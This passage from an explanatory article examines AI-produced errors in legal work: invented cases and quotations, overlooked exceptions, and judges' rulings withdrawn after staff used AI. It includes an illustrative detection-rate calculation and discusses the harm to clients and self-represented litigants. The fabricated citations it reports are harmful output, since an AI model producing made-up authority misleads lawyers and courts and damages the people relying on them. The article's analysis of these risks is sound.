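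Sometimes the opposing party catches the errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a challenge to a change in military health coverage, the plaintiff noticed that a government lawyer had invented quotations and misrepresented the holdings of cases, and the court confirmed this after checking.

A simple example shows how much unequal detection could distort the record. Suppose 1,000 filings cite an invented case and another 1,000 overlook an exception. If courts identify and record 30% of the first group but only 1% of the second, the published decisions will contain 300 fabrications and 10 missed exceptions:

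300 / (300 + 10) ≈ 97%

With these detection rates, fabrications would make up about 97% of the recorded errors even if both mistakes were equally common. The rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

The same bias affects the recent decline. If newer models invent fewer cases but overlook exceptions as often as before, the count will fall while the less visible errors continue. Sanctions may also encourage lawyers to focus on checking that citations exist, since courts punish invented citations most visibly.

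### Who bears the errors that nobody catches

Clients can suffer even when a court catches a lawyer's mistake. In *Farris*, the defendant had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs before the court would consider his sentence. In *Withers*, both clients lost their legal teams, although the judge accused neither client of wrongdoing. The clients in both cases still got a chance to correct the problem.

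A client whose lawyer overlooks an exception may never learn why the case failed. Much legal advice also never reaches a judge. If a lawyer wrongly says that a deadline has passed, the client may give up a valid claim without any opponent or court reviewing the advice.

People without lawyers have less protection because they usually have no professional to check an AI answer or to hold responsible when it is wrong. In June 2023, a Maine court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal costs, according to Charlotin. People without lawyers are also poorly placed to notice mistakes by the other side's lawyer, and a duty on lawyers to examine their opponents' filings, the question raised in Virginia, would not help them.

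Courts have to investigate errors, and they sometimes repeat them in their own rulings. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals set aside a trial court's order in a divorce case because it relied on nonexistent cases. In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and both later acknowledged that their staff had used AI. Lawyers noticed and reported that the New Jersey opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases.

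A ruling that misapplied an exception would be harder to spot. Until a higher court corrected it, lawyers could cite it as genuine authority, and a research tool could retrieve it and repeat the mistake with a valid citation.
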